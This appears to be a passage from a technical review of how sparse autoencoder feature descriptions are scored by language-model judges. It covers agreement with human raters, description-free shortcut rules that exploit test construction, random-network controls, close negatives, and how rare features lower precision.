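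Averages also hide how much people differ. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), people rated how well models had interpreted what someone said. The reliability of one person's rating was only 0.49 to 0.55, on a scale where 1 means that the differences between ratings come entirely from the items and not from the raters. The averaged ratings were acceptably reliable. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of k raters, when each has reliability r, is

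R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

If the correlation between two raters is r = 0.5, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.8 for the average of four raters. A judge that disagrees with one person about one token may therefore be at least as reliable as that person, and an answer key for single tokens needs ratings from several people per token.

Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to judge descriptions that link a feature's input to its output. To check the judge, they had two researchers with experience of sparse autoencoders rate how plausible that link was for 40 features, also from 1 to 5, without seeing each other's ratings. The judge's ratings had Spearman correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with those of the two researchers, not far below the 0.87 between the researchers themselves. When a rating of 4 or more counted as a pass, the judge agreed with one researcher on 38 features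 and with the other on 37.

The two people agreed less when they had to classify the link as the same concept, a shift to a different but related one, or no coherent connection. They chose the same label for 70% of the features, with a kappa of 0.58, compared with a kappa of 0.83 for pass or fail. Raters might also agree less about relevance if they are asked to make fine distinctions.

*RouterInterp* (2026) has the study design closest to what judging single tokens requires. It describes what determines how mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks. Two people and a language-model judge did the same task, independently giving each example a yes-or-no label. Raw agreement and kappa were about as high between a person and the judge as between the two people, with no statistically significant difference. But a small study could easily miss a real difference,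 and sparse autoencoder features may be harder or easier to judge than these examples.

None of these studies had people and a language model judge answer the same question about one marked token and one sparse autoencoder feature. Agreement rates on whole passages and correlations between feature scores are at best indirect evidence for using a model to judge whether a feature is relevant to a token.

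### What people can and cannot confirm

Like the judge, people who read only a description and a passage can directly assess only fit. Agreement with them therefore supports the judge's answers about fit, but not its answers about firing or effect.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) measured how well people can predict firing from a feature's description. Three annotators each read descriptions of 50 features and, for each feature, picked which of two similar texts activated it. They averaged 43.67 correct answers (87%) with the best descriptions and 37.33 (75%) with descriptions from a GPT model, where guessing would give 50%. A judge that matched these annotators' answers exactly would still be wrong about firing in a quarter of the pairs with the GPT descriptions.

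Tian and colleagues found that features sometimes stay inactive on passages that people can barely tell from activating ones, so better reading can't remove all of these errors.

People aren't necessarily better than models at predicting activations. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of image features, found that a Gemma model working from captions got higher simulation scores than the average human user. But 7 of the 16 users were better than Gemma at recognising cases where the feature was inactive throughout. The comparison covered only two features. If this pattern holds more generally, it matters for judging single tokens, because a feature is nearly always inactive on a given token.

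To judge a feature's effect, people need to see what the model writes when the feature's strength is changed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had three graduate students do the output test described earlier for 100 features. The researchers then left out one student at a time and checked whether that student or the judge agreed better with the other two. The judge passed against all three students, with an allowance of 0.15 because it is cheaper to use.

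Six graduate students also rated how faithfully descriptions captured what activates a feature and what it does to the output. Their ratings broadly matched the automatic tests, but descriptions based on promoted tokens scored slightly lower than expected on output. The researchers suspected that people find it hard to notice subtle changes spread over several texts. Human ratings may therefore be a less reliable standard for judging what a feature does to the output than for judging what activates it.

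A judge can also be much too quick to conclude that a feature has an effect. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) looked for features that change a personality trait the model expresses, such as how outgoing it seems. Qwen3-235B-Thinking and three psychologists read outputs produced at different strengths of 723 candidate features and decided whether each feature clearly shifted the trait. The psychologists first answered separately, with an average multi-rater kappa of 0.74, and then settled their disagreements by discussion.

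| | Psychologists: yes | Psychologists: no |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen: yes | 103 | 183 |
| Qwen: no | 35 | 402 |

The paper emphasises that Qwen accepted 75% of the features that the psychologists accepted, but the psychologists rejected 64% of the features that Qwen accepted. Overall agreement works out at 70%, and kappa at only 0.31. Qwen accepted about twice as many features as the psychologists did, even though its prompt instructed it to reject a feature if unsure. In the final procedure, a psychologist checks the model's labels and refers uncertain cases to a panel of three.

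## Controls without the description or the trained model

A judge that agrees with people may still get a high score because the test is too easy. To check for this, a researcher can remove whatever the score is supposed to measure and repeat the test. A high score is not evidence that the description is good if the score stays high without the right description. Nor is it evidence that the trained model learned the features if features from an untrained model score as well.

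The judge may have worked properly even if a control fails. Suppose the longest answer is correct for nearly every question in a multiple-choice exam. A student who knows the subject might get 84%, while one who always picks the longest answer gets 97%. The first student's mark doesn't prove that they know the subject, because a student could get a higher mark without knowing it.

### Wrong descriptions

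The simplest control gives the judge a description that doesn't belong to the feature. When Paulo and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the median fuzzing and detection scores fell to 0.51, and the median simulation score fell from 0.29 to −0.02. All three are close to chance, so the judge's answers depended on the description. Chen got the same result with Jev, the commercial decision model. On 50 GPT-2 features, Jev's balanced accuracy in detection was 0.803 with the real descriptions and 0.504 when the descriptions were shuffled among the features.

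Half of the individual fuzzing scores with random descriptions lay between 0.45 and 0.57, a wider range than chance would produce with 200 independent test passages. Some random descriptions, especially vague ones, probably fit the feature by accident, so this control needs to be run on many features.

A shuffled description shows whether the judge uses the description. It does not show whether the test could be passed without one.

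### Answering by counting marks

Chen tested this with description-free rules, which use only how an item was built (the token positions, the marks and which passage a token belongs to) and not the words of the passage.

The main test used fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for one GPT-2 autoencoder. A typical run has 20 active passages and 5 negatives, and the software marks tokens differently in each:

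- In an active passage, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum.
- In a negative, it marks n tokens at random positions, where n is the average number of active tokens in the run's active passages, rounded up.

The average includes weakly active tokens that fall below the 30% cutoff and so get no mark. If a passage has activations of 10 and 2 on two tokens and zero elsewhere, both tokens count towards n, but only the first gets a mark. As a result, the negatives had 3.6 marks on average, compared with 1.9 for the active passages.

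In the run for feature 24047, every negative has two marks and every active passage has one. The *count rule* gives "no" if a passage has exactly n marks, here two, and "yes" otherwise. It therefore accepts all 20 active passages and rejects all 5 negatives, for a balanced accuracy of 1, without using any of the words in the passages. The run is fairly typical, since Chen chose one on which Gemini 2.0 Flash had its median accuracy and the rule had its most common accuracy.

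Over 1,001 runs covering 500 features, the count rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, against 0.838 for the stored judges, almost all of which were Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B. The rule's only mistakes were on active passages that happened to have n marks, which were 613 of the roughly 10,000 given to each judge. It therefore got about 94% of active passages and all negatives right, which averages to 0.97.

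The positions of the marks also reveal the answer. The stored passages are centred on the strongest activation, so their middle token nearly always has a mark. In the negatives, the software resets its random-number generator before choosing positions, so the marks tend to fall in the same places, which rarely include the middle. Answering yes whenever the middle token is marked scored 0.979. With truly random positions in the negatives, it would have scored 0.880.

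Neuronpedia stored the judges' verdicts but not the marks, so Chen reconstructed the marks. A version of Neuronpedia's scoring code produced identical marks on all 50,699 items in a larger set of 2,030 runs and reproduced the stored order of the items. The reconstruction is probably right, although nobody outside Neuronpedia can confirm which version of the code Neuronpedia used.

### Rules without the count

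The count rule has an advantage over the judges, because Chen gave it n. Three other rules use only the marks.

| Rule for answering yes | First 500 GPT-2 features | Another 500 GPT-2 features | 12 Gemma 2 2B features |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of marks is not n | 0.969 | 0.959 | 0.981 |
| There are fewer marks than the run's largest count | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.837 |
| The marks form one unbroken span | 0.924 | 0.913 | 0.730 |
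| The number of marks is not the run's most common count | 0.173 | not tested | 0.442 |
| Stored judges, for comparison | 0.838 | 0.844 | 0.794 |

The last rule fails on GPT-2 because active passages outnumber negatives by four to one, so the most common count is usually that of the active passages. The rule would score 0.827 if its answers were reversed.

Chen thought of these rules after seeing the first results, so those results could make the rules look better than they are. But the largest-count and unbroken-span rules did almost as well on the second set of GPT-2 features, for which Chen had fixed them in advance. The Gemma results are inconclusive, with only 27 runs.

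The unbroken-span rule is the most relevant to a judge because it requires only the passage being judged. A judge that is given five passages at a time can't determine the largest count in a run of 25, but it can detect when marks are scattered across a sentence.

EleutherAI's current software has a similar flaw. When Chen rebuilt its items, every negative had a mark at position 24 of the 32-token passage (counting from zero), compared with 4.3% of active passages. Answering yes whenever position 24 is unmarked scored 0.978. Detection, including SAEBench's version, avoids this problem because its passages have no marks.

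### Matching the marks

How well a rule can do from marks alone depends on how much the marks differ between active passages and negatives. Let P₊(s) be the share of active passages with mark pattern s, and P₋(s) the share of negatives with that pattern. The total variation distance between them is

TV = ½ Σ |P₊(s) − P₋(s)|, summed over all patterns,

and every rule that uses only the marks satisfies

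balanced accuracy ≤ ½ (1 + TV).

For feature 24047, no pattern occurs in both groups, so TV is 1 and a perfect score is possible. Suppose instead that 60% of active passages and 20% of negatives have one mark, and the rest have two. TV for the number of marks is then ½ (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4, so a rule that uses only that number can score at most 0.7. A rule that says yes when there is one mark reaches 0.7, because it gets 60% of active passages and 80% of negatives right. If each pattern is equally common in both groups, TV is 0 and no rule based only on the patterns can score above chance.

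To fix the test, Chen gave each negative the marks of an active passage of the same length. The count rule's score fell from 0.969 to 0.499, and the middle-token rule's score fell from 0.979 to 0.494.

Matching the marks hardly changed Llama 3.1 70B's score. Run locally, the model had scored 0.861 on the original items, and the change was −0.001, with a 95% interval from −0.005 to 0.003. It evidently hadn't been relying on the marks to identify negatives. Its score on the repaired items is also far above what any rule using only the marks can achieve, so on those items the score itself shows that the model used the words.

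Other judges may behave differently. Gemma 3 27B scored 0.028 higher with matched marks, mainly because it rejected more negatives, but a quarter of its calls returned answers the software couldn't read. Chen couldn't repeat the test with Gemini 2.0 Flash because Google had retired it. In the stored runs, Gemini had accepted active passages 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked. For Llama, the difference was 4 points and could have been due to chance. If passages with an unmarked middle token were simply harder, Llama should have had more trouble with them too.

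For questions about single tokens, the fix is simply to mark exactly one token in every passage and to match the distribution of marked positions in the negative passages to that in the active ones. This does not remove clues in the text itself, such as an obviously unrelated topic.

### Shortcuts in simulation

Simulation has no marks, but a token's position in Neuronpedia's 17-token passages still helps predict where the feature is active. In 91.3% of the passages with any activation, the strongest is on the ninth token, the middle one. If 20 passages have the same activation on the middle token and zero elsewhere, and 5 have no activation at all, predicting 1 for every middle token and 0 for the rest gives a correlation of 0.89. On the real passages, this rule averaged 0.732 over 500 features. Even with the descriptions, Jev averaged 0.478 on a smaller set from the same source.

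Chen also trained a small language model to predict which tokens in these passages were active. With descriptions, it scored 0.526 on new features, while a copy trained without them scored 0.438, 83% as much. The version with descriptions fell to 0.193 on passages not centred on the activation.

OpenAI's 2023 neuron tests allow a different shortcut. They mix passages that strongly activate the neuron with random ones, so a judge gets credit for telling the two kinds apart. On 400 neurons, predicting each passage's true average activation at every token gave a correlation of 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. This comparison favours the averages because they are calculated from the true activations. Some of the credit for telling passages apart is deserved, because a good description should help a judge recognise the right ones.

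To remove the position shortcut, Chen cut new 64-token passages so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere. Predicting activity in the middle now scored 0.003, and the best fixed position, picked with hindsight, scored 0.015.

| Judge on the new passages | Real description | Shuffled description |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.019 |

Jev did better with the real description than with a shuffled one for 46 of the 49 features, and Llama did for 41. But a shuffled description can still be of some use. For feature 48, Jev's correlation was 0.307 using the real description and 0.113 using a shuffled one.

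Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about a description only if it passes two tests. Let S be the score of the best description-free rule on the same items. Then

score with the real description > S, and

score with a shuffled description ≤ S.

If S is the score of the best fixed position, Jev passes both tests, the second only narrowly. On the original fuzzing items, the stored judges fail the first test by a wide margin because the count rule beats them.

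The new passages still include both active and random ones. A control that predicted each passage's true average activation scored 0.166. Jev beat this control for 34 of the 49 features, but that result was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### Whether the shortcuts change rankings

Many researchers use these scores to compare features or autoencoders, and a shortcut that raised every score equally would do little harm to those comparisons. To test whether the position shortcut changes how features rank, Chen compared Jev's simulation scores for 49 features on the stored passages and on the new ones. If the shortcut determined the ranking, the scores on the stored passages should follow the middle-token rule's scores more closely than they follow Jev's scores on the new passages.

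The rank correlation was 0.51 with the middle-token rule and 0.73 with the new scores. Chen had decided in advance to conclude that there was harm only if the first correlation was clearly higher, so this result did not show harm. Jev's scores were generally higher on the stored passages, but a separate experiment traced the difference to the passages' length.

The test may not be sensitive enough to detect real harm. Chen added a position clue to some passages and repeated the analysis 200 times at each of several clue strengths, and the test never detected harm. But the added clue had hardly changed the ranking, so there was little to detect. We don't know how large a distortion the test would detect in real data.

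Chen also checked a published comparison between two autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B. Paulo and colleagues had reported median fuzzing scores of 0.76 for the one with 131,000 features and 0.73 for the one with 16,000. In Chen's local test, matching the marks changed the gap between the two autoencoders' scores by only 0.004. However, the smaller autoencoder scored slightly higher both before and after the marks were matched, so the test didn't reproduce the published order.

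Chen's results are therefore a reason to distrust the level of a fuzzing score on these items, but not to discard published rankings.

### Features of a random network

The controls so far test whether a score depends on the description. Another question is whether a high score shows that the model being studied learned something.

Paulo and colleagues used a randomly initialised autoencoder as a baseline. In the version they describe, each of 131,072 features has a random direction, and only the 50 highest activations are kept at each token. The explainer described these features in the usual way. Their median scores were 0.55 for fuzzing and 0.54 for detection, close to the scores for random descriptions.

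This seems reassuring, but Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, got a very different result by randomising the language model and training the autoencoder. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared several versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before any training
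- the trained model with its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance, with or without its trained *embeddings*, the vectors that represent each token at the start
- a noise control, in which each token of the input got a new random vector every time it appeared.

They trained autoencoders at several layers of each version. Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features per autoencoder and then judged the descriptions by fuzzing. The main measure was AUC.

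For the largest model, the curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control was near chance. Heap and colleagues show the results as graphs, so the exact gaps are hard to state. They say that the randomised versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, and that the gap narrowed as the models grew.

These examples from the 6.9-billion-parameter model suggest why random networks do so well. The descriptions are shortened.

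| Network | Active tokens in the strongest examples | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | papers | The word "papers", often for academic or legal documents |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | small | Adjectives describing size, or the things they describe |
| Random weights and embeddings | Stark | People or entities with authority over something |
| Trained | Development, Authority | Economic concepts, development and business |

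Even in a random network, the word "papers" always starts with the same vector, and later layers transform it in a fixed way. The autoencoder can assign a feature to the resulting pattern. In the noise control, "papers" has no consistent vector, and the scores drop sharply.

A small calculation makes this more general. Suppose an input vector is a sum of a few concept vectors, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the concept vectors and most entries of z are zero. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W gives

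Wx = (WD)z.

The same few entries of z are still active, and only the concept directions have changed. Real layers are not purely linear, but Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that random networks could preserve this sparse structure and perhaps strengthen it. They did not determine whether preserving or strengthening it matters more in transformers.

The result undermines the claim that a feature with a high score reflects something the language model learned, but it doesn't cast doubt on a judge's verdicts about firing or fit. The judge is correct to accept the description "the word 'papers'" for a feature that fires on "papers".

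The description of the "Stark" feature misses an obvious pattern, since the feature's strongest examples come from "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". A judge that applied this description correctly would often be wrong about whether the feature fires.

### Telling learned features apart

To measure how far features go beyond single words, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens in its strongest examples. If p_i is the share of the total activation on token i, the entropy is

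H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i.

A feature has an entropy of 0 if it is active on only one token, and 2 if it is equally active on four different tokens.

Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but not of the randomised ones, where it was usually lower. The randomised models also had lower fuzzing scores for features with more varied tokens. Only the trained model had features with both high entropy and high scores, meaning that they responded to many different words with something describable in common.

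Entropy is only a rough guide. The noise control also had high entropy, because its features were active on many different tokens for no describable reason. A feature for a single word has low entropy but can still be something a model learned. Even so, entropy partly distinguishes an autoencoder full of single-word features from one with many broader concepts, a difference that an average score hides.

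Heap and colleagues tested one family of language models with one explainer, and their conclusion is about average scores. They don't claim that autoencoders fail to find learned features in trained models. According to a reply in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, other interpretability researchers considered the results valid but thought the scoring pipeline partly explained them. That explanation fits the examples above, since a feature that responds to one word can easily score well on a test with random negatives.

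Trained autoencoders scored well even on random language models, while random autoencoders scored near chance on a trained one. The studies used different language models and measures, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But the results suggest that much of what makes features easy to describe comes from training the autoencoder on text with recurring words, even when the language model is untrained.

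### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised only part of the autoencoder. They had reason to doubt that autoencoders find the right features. On artificial data built from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others, three of four types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, although they accounted for about 71% of the variance.

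For real language models, they compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted versions:

- In the *frozen decoder*, each feature's decoder direction is random and never changes.
- In the *soft-frozen decoder*, the direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or more.
- In the *frozen encoder*, the encoder's template for each feature is random and fixed, while its activation threshold and the decoder can still learn.

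They scored 200 features from each autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B. GPT-4o mini described each feature from up to 15 of its strongest passages, then judged 50 active and 50 random inactive passages. The passages had no marked tokens, so the test resembles detection.

For one common type of autoencoder, average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained version and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Features in the restricted versions had descriptions such as words for kindness or expressions about deadlines. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a high score of this kind isn't enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

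The soft-frozen result is weaker evidence than it appears because the encoder, which determines when a feature fires, was still free to learn. A nearly random decoder therefore need not lower the judge's score much.

A cosine similarity of 0.8 also leaves more room than it suggests. If r is the random starting direction and g is any direction at right angles to it, both of length 1, the decoder can move to

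d = 0.8r + 0.6g.

This direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to g. In this model's 2,304-dimensional space, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues show that a soft-frozen feature is extremely unlikely to reach a similarity of 0.8 to an arbitrary true direction, but it can still move a long way towards one.

They did try stricter limits. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, the most a feature could gain in a new direction was about 0.31. The autoencoder's reconstructions got worse, but its score for identifying concepts such as sentiment from a single feature fell only from 0.659 to 0.637. So the greater freedom to change direction under the looser limit doesn't explain all of the good results, though this check didn't include the judge's scores.

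The frozen encoder is the more relevant control for a judge, because its random templates largely determine which text activates each feature. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, so learning the encoder helped a great deal. Those 30% still had usable descriptions, however. With tens of thousands of features, some random templates will match recognisable kinds of text by chance.

The fully trained autoencoders also did better on other tests. They were significantly better at reconstructing the model's activity in all 30 comparisons, at identifying concepts from single features in 21 of 30, and at changing specific facts in the model's output in 20 of 30. These tests had only three training runs per version, and the judge's scores came from one run, so it is unclear how reliable the gap between 0.88 and 0.90 is.

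One objection is that features may be meaningful as groups rather than one at a time. Korznikov and colleagues reply that researchers describe and change features individually, so each one needs to be meaningful. They also tested groups of five, and the best restricted version was only 3 to 8% behind the fully trained one.

They recommend training all three restricted versions alongside any new autoencoder, testing them on the same measures, and reporting the gap on each measure separately. The gap between the new autoencoder and the frozen-encoder version is the most useful for a claim about a judge's scores.

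## Close negative examples and rare features

Matching the marks, as Chen did, prevents a rule that ignores the text from passing a fuzzing test, but it doesn't make the negative examples hard. For example, a judge will rarely think a feature for American football positions is active in a passage about cooking, wherever the marks fall.

Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own tests. Because features are so sparse, random negatives are very diverse, and few resemble the passages that activate the feature. The word a feature fires on seldom appears in them, so the test can't show whether the feature fires on that word in general or only in a particular context. Suppose "stop" makes up one token in 10,000. A hundred negatives of 32 tokens each will contain it 0.32 times on average, and about 73% of such test sets won't contain it at all. In those sets, the explanations "the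 word 'stop'" and "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" get the same score, even if the feature never fires on "stop" in other contexts.

### Negatives that resemble the positives

The obvious remedy is to pick negatives that look like positives. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, choose inactive sentences by similarity and find that these close negatives are better at refuting descriptions. They argue that automatic descriptions tend to be too broad and overlook features with several meanings. Random negatives hide both faults, since a cooking passage fits neither a broad description of a football feature nor a narrow one. Ma and colleagues also split each description into components and revise it using a tree-based search, which improved the descriptions.

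Close negatives can also come from the autoencoder itself. Features whose decoder directions have a high cosine similarity often activate on related text, so passages that activate one can serve as negatives for the other. In 2024, EleutherAI used the passages that most strongly activated each feature's ten nearest neighbours as negatives. Balanced accuracy in detection fell from over 80% to about chance, then recovered as the neighbours got more distant.

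That result makes the descriptions look worse than they are. Similar features often fire on the same passages, and EleutherAI didn't remove the overlaps. If a passage about a tight end activates both a tight-end feature and a general football feature, the test counts it as a negative for the general feature and marks a correct "yes" as a mistake.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this by using only passages on which the tested feature is inactive. Each passage ends at the token in question and includes up to 32 tokens before it, so the test is close to asking about a single token. Two open models, Qwen2.5 32B and Mistral Small 24B, described the features and judged each other's descriptions. The table shows the average AUC for 100 randomly chosen features per autoencoder.

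| Model studied | Mistral judging, random negatives | Mistral judging, close negatives | Qwen judging, random negatives | Qwen judging, close negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 | 0.714 | 0.672 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 | 0.791 | 0.713 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.783 | 0.691 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.832 | 0.708 | 0.786 | 0.705 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.833 | 0.675 | 0.777 | 0.675 |
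| Average of all eight models | 0.792 | 0.677 | 0.757 | 0.679 |

Close negatives lower the scores, but not to chance. An AUC of 0.68 means a close negative outranks an active passage about a third of the time.

With random negatives, Mistral's AUC is 0.08 higher for Gemma 2 9B than for GPT-2, but this difference disappears with close negatives. Compared with GPT-2's feature descriptions, Gemma's seem to help the judge rule out unrelated text but not related text. Both judges date from 2024 or early 2025. A stronger one might do better, though no judge can recover a distinction that the description leaves out.

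### Descriptions that are too broad

A language model can also write close negatives from a feature's description. If a new passage fits the description but the feature is inactive on it, the description is probably too broad. The table shows four cases in which a more careful method replaced a broad description with a narrower one. The first two come from *SAEExplainer* and the others from Han and colleagues.

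| Original description, shortened | What activates the feature |
|---|---|
| Web development instructions | The Dart programming language and its libraries |
| Third-person singular verbs | The word "Hates" in film titles |
| Land-based habitats, animals or planets | The word "terrestrial" and fragments of it |
| Java exceptions, especially invalid arguments | The text "IllegalArgument" |

Passages based on the first two original descriptions didn't activate the features. A judge given the first description would mark a tutorial on web page layout as relevant, and a judge given the second would do the same for "walks" in "she walks home". Both examples fit their descriptions, but neither activates the feature described.

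Broad descriptions seem to be common. Han and colleagues scored descriptions by whether GPT-5 could use them to write text that activates the feature. Descriptions produced in Neuronpedia's usual way averaged 0.30 across four layers in each of three models, while the revised descriptions averaged 0.59. In the deepest layer tested, the usual descriptions scored only 0.09 to 0.28. Tian and colleagues found the same problem when they had a model write passages similar to those that activate a feature. Adding the automatic description to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

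This kind of test can also miss a description that is too broad. Suppose a feature responds to "stop" only in the phrase "don't stop", but its description just says "stop". A model given that description may write only sentences with "don't stop", all of which will activate the feature. EleutherAI suggests making negative examples from activating text instead, by swapping the active word for a synonym that doesn't activate the feature or by replacing the context around it. Replacing the context would turn "don't stop" into "the bus stop", which fits the description but doesn't activate the feature.

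In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to features that seem to track reasoning. They insert particular tokens into other text and have a language model construct counterexamples. Some of the features may respond to the wording that usually accompanies reasoning, in which case "reasoning" would describe them too broadly.

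Narrowing a description can also make a judge miss relevant tokens. If the description of the "stop" feature mentions only "don't", the judge will wrongly reject every "won't stop". For a rare feature, though, false positives are usually a much bigger problem than misses.

### How rarity multiplies false positives

As an earlier example showed, a judge that does well on a balanced test can have very low precision on ordinary text. How low depends partly on its *specificity*, the share of inactive tokens for which it correctly says no. If r is its recall, s its specificity and π the share of tokens on which the feature is active, then

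precision = rπ / (rπ + (1 − s)(1 − π)).

Take a judge with a recall of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and give it 100,000 tokens.

| | Half the tokens are active | One token in 1,000 is active |
|---|---|---|
| Active tokens | 50,000 | 100 |
| Correct yes answers | 45,000 | 90 |
| Inactive tokens | 50,000 | 99,900 |
| Wrong yes answers | 2,500 | 4,995 |
| Precision | 94.7% | 1.8% |

In both columns, a yes from this judge multiplies the odds that the feature is active by 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. Starting from even odds, that gives 18 to 1. Starting from 1 to 999, it gives 18 to 999, so the feature is still almost certainly inactive.

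At this rate, half of the judge's yes answers would be right only if it wrongly answered yes on no more than about one inactive token in 1,100. The usual tests are too small to confirm an error rate that low. Even if a judge makes no mistakes on 100 independent negatives, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 3%, which would put its precision below 3%.

Close negatives can cause most of the errors even when they are scarce. Suppose 1% of the inactive tokens are close ones, such as "stop" in the wrong context, and the judge marks half of those and 0.1% of the rest as relevant. In the right-hand column, it would give about 500 wrong answers on close tokens and 99 on all the others. Its specificity would be 99.4%, but its precision would be only 13%. Halving the error rate on the close tokens would raise the precision to about 21%, while removing every error on the other tokens would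 raise it only to 15%.

A test containing only close negatives would instead understate this judge's specificity on ordinary text, putting it at 50%. To predict performance there, a researcher needs to measure the error rate on each kind of negative separately and weight each rate by how often that kind occurs.

### Asking only about active features

The judge often does not need to guess whether a feature is active, because anyone who can run the model and the autoencoder can read off the active features at a token, then ask the judge which of their descriptions fit. That might mean 100 questions per token instead of a million.

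It also removes most of the base-rate problem. If 60 of the 100 descriptions fit the token, a judge that accepts 90% of the fitting descriptions and rejects 95% of the others gives 54 correct yes answers and 2 wrong ones, for a precision of 96%. But a yes now means that the description suits a token where the feature is already known to fire, and a no points to a poor description or an activation that the description doesn't cover.

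Paulo and colleagues give a realistic sample of the descriptions a judge would face. They took a quotation in which a man praises an "awesome opportunity", picked four tokens, and listed the descriptions of randomly selected features that activated strongly on them. One description is of feminine pronouns and nouns, which fits the "her" and "she" in the quotation. Another is of online platforms, accounts and transactions, but the quotation isn't about any of these. A third is of proper and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas or concepts, which would fit almost any noun.

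The third description shows the weakness of this approach. A judge given only active features will repeatedly accept vague descriptions, because the test includes no tokens that those descriptions should exclude. Adding descriptions of similar features that are inactive at the token would help. If the judge accepts these about as often as it accepts descriptions of active features, its yes answers give little information about the particular feature.

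Nor can a list of active features reveal the opposite failure, in which the description fits a token but the feature is inactive there.

### Features that are inactive on fitting text

The test by Tian and colleagues described earlier measures a feature's *sensitivity*, the probability that it activates on text similar to text that already activates it. One of the new passages written for a feature that responds to watermelons was a list of sorbet ingredients.

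Leaving the description out of the prompt helps distinguish a faulty description from a faulty feature. When a feature doesn't fire on text written from its description, the description may be wrong. If the text is instead modelled on the feature's own activating passages and is really similar to them, the fault is more likely to be in the feature. In the human comparison described earlier, only one of the 62 non-activating passages that people rated seemed unrelated to the originals, which supports the assumption that the new text is similar.

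Most features had high sensitivity, but average sensitivity fell as autoencoders got wider. In the Gemma Scope autoencoders for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, it was 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. The average share of similar passages on which a feature was inactive roughly doubled, from 6–8% to 13–15%. Even a perfect reader with a perfect description would produce false positives on about that share of such passages. The decline remained after Tian and colleagues controlled for how often features fire, and appeared in all seven types of autoencoder in the smaller SAEBench collection.

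The comparison between widths covers only features that passed the filters. The filters excluded 51% of features at the smaller width and 79% at the larger one, partly because rare features had too few passages. Among the remaining features in one large autoencoder, rarity made almost no difference to sensitivity.

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that rare features had lower sensitivity than common ones, meaning they were less likely to remain active when a text was paraphrased. The paper tested TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k highest-scoring features and set the rest to zero. In GPT-2, as the width grew from 3,072 to 12,288 features and k from 32 to 128, the sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.650 to 0.585, while that of common features stayed above 0.95.

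To separate the effects of width and k, Huang and colleagues tested every combination of three widths and three values of k. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered rare-feature sensitivity from 0.645 to 0.497 on average, while changing the width shifted it by only about 0.02. With a larger k, more of the selected features score barely above the features left out, and a small change in wording can reverse their order. One rare feature ranked 128th of the 128 selected, 0.022 above the cutoff. After a paraphrase that kept the meaning, it dropped to 155th and became inactive.

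The two studies disagree about the cause. Tian and colleagues found that width lowers sensitivity and that autoencoders with more active features have higher sensitivity, while Huang and colleagues found that width had almost no effect and that more active features were harmful. The Gemma Scope autoencoders give each feature its own threshold, so features don't compete for a fixed number of places, but this can't fully explain the disagreement because Tian and colleagues saw a similar though noisier pattern in other types of autoencoder. The measurements also differ, because Huang and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a text before applying the autoencoder, so their results don't directly show what happens at a single token. Their "rare" features were active on 0.5% to 5% of the data, at least five times as often as the one-in-a-thousand feature above.

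Both results are still a reason to record more than whether the feature was active. A feature has an activation of zero whether its score was just below the cutoff or far below it, but a judgment of "relevant" conflicts much less with the model's activity in the first case.

### Absorption

One cause of low sensitivity is absorption, which kept the letter-S feature inactive on "short" in the earlier example. Absorption can affect any features that form a hierarchy, such as a mathematics feature and an algebra feature.

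A small calculation shows how the penalty on active features causes this. Suppose that all mathematical text adds a direction m to the model's vector and that algebra adds a further direction a, with both directions of length 1 and at right angles. The autoencoder can reconstruct m + a at an algebra token in two ways:

- The mathematics feature contributes m and the algebra feature contributes a. Two features are active, at a cost of 2λ.
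- The algebra feature contributes m + a by itself. One feature is active, at a cost of λ.

The reconstruction is the same, so training favours the second arrangement. The mathematics feature must then be inactive on algebra, which its encoder can achieve with the template m − a. This template scores (m − a) · m = 1 on geometry, where the vector contains only m, and (m − a) · (m + a) = 0 on algebra.

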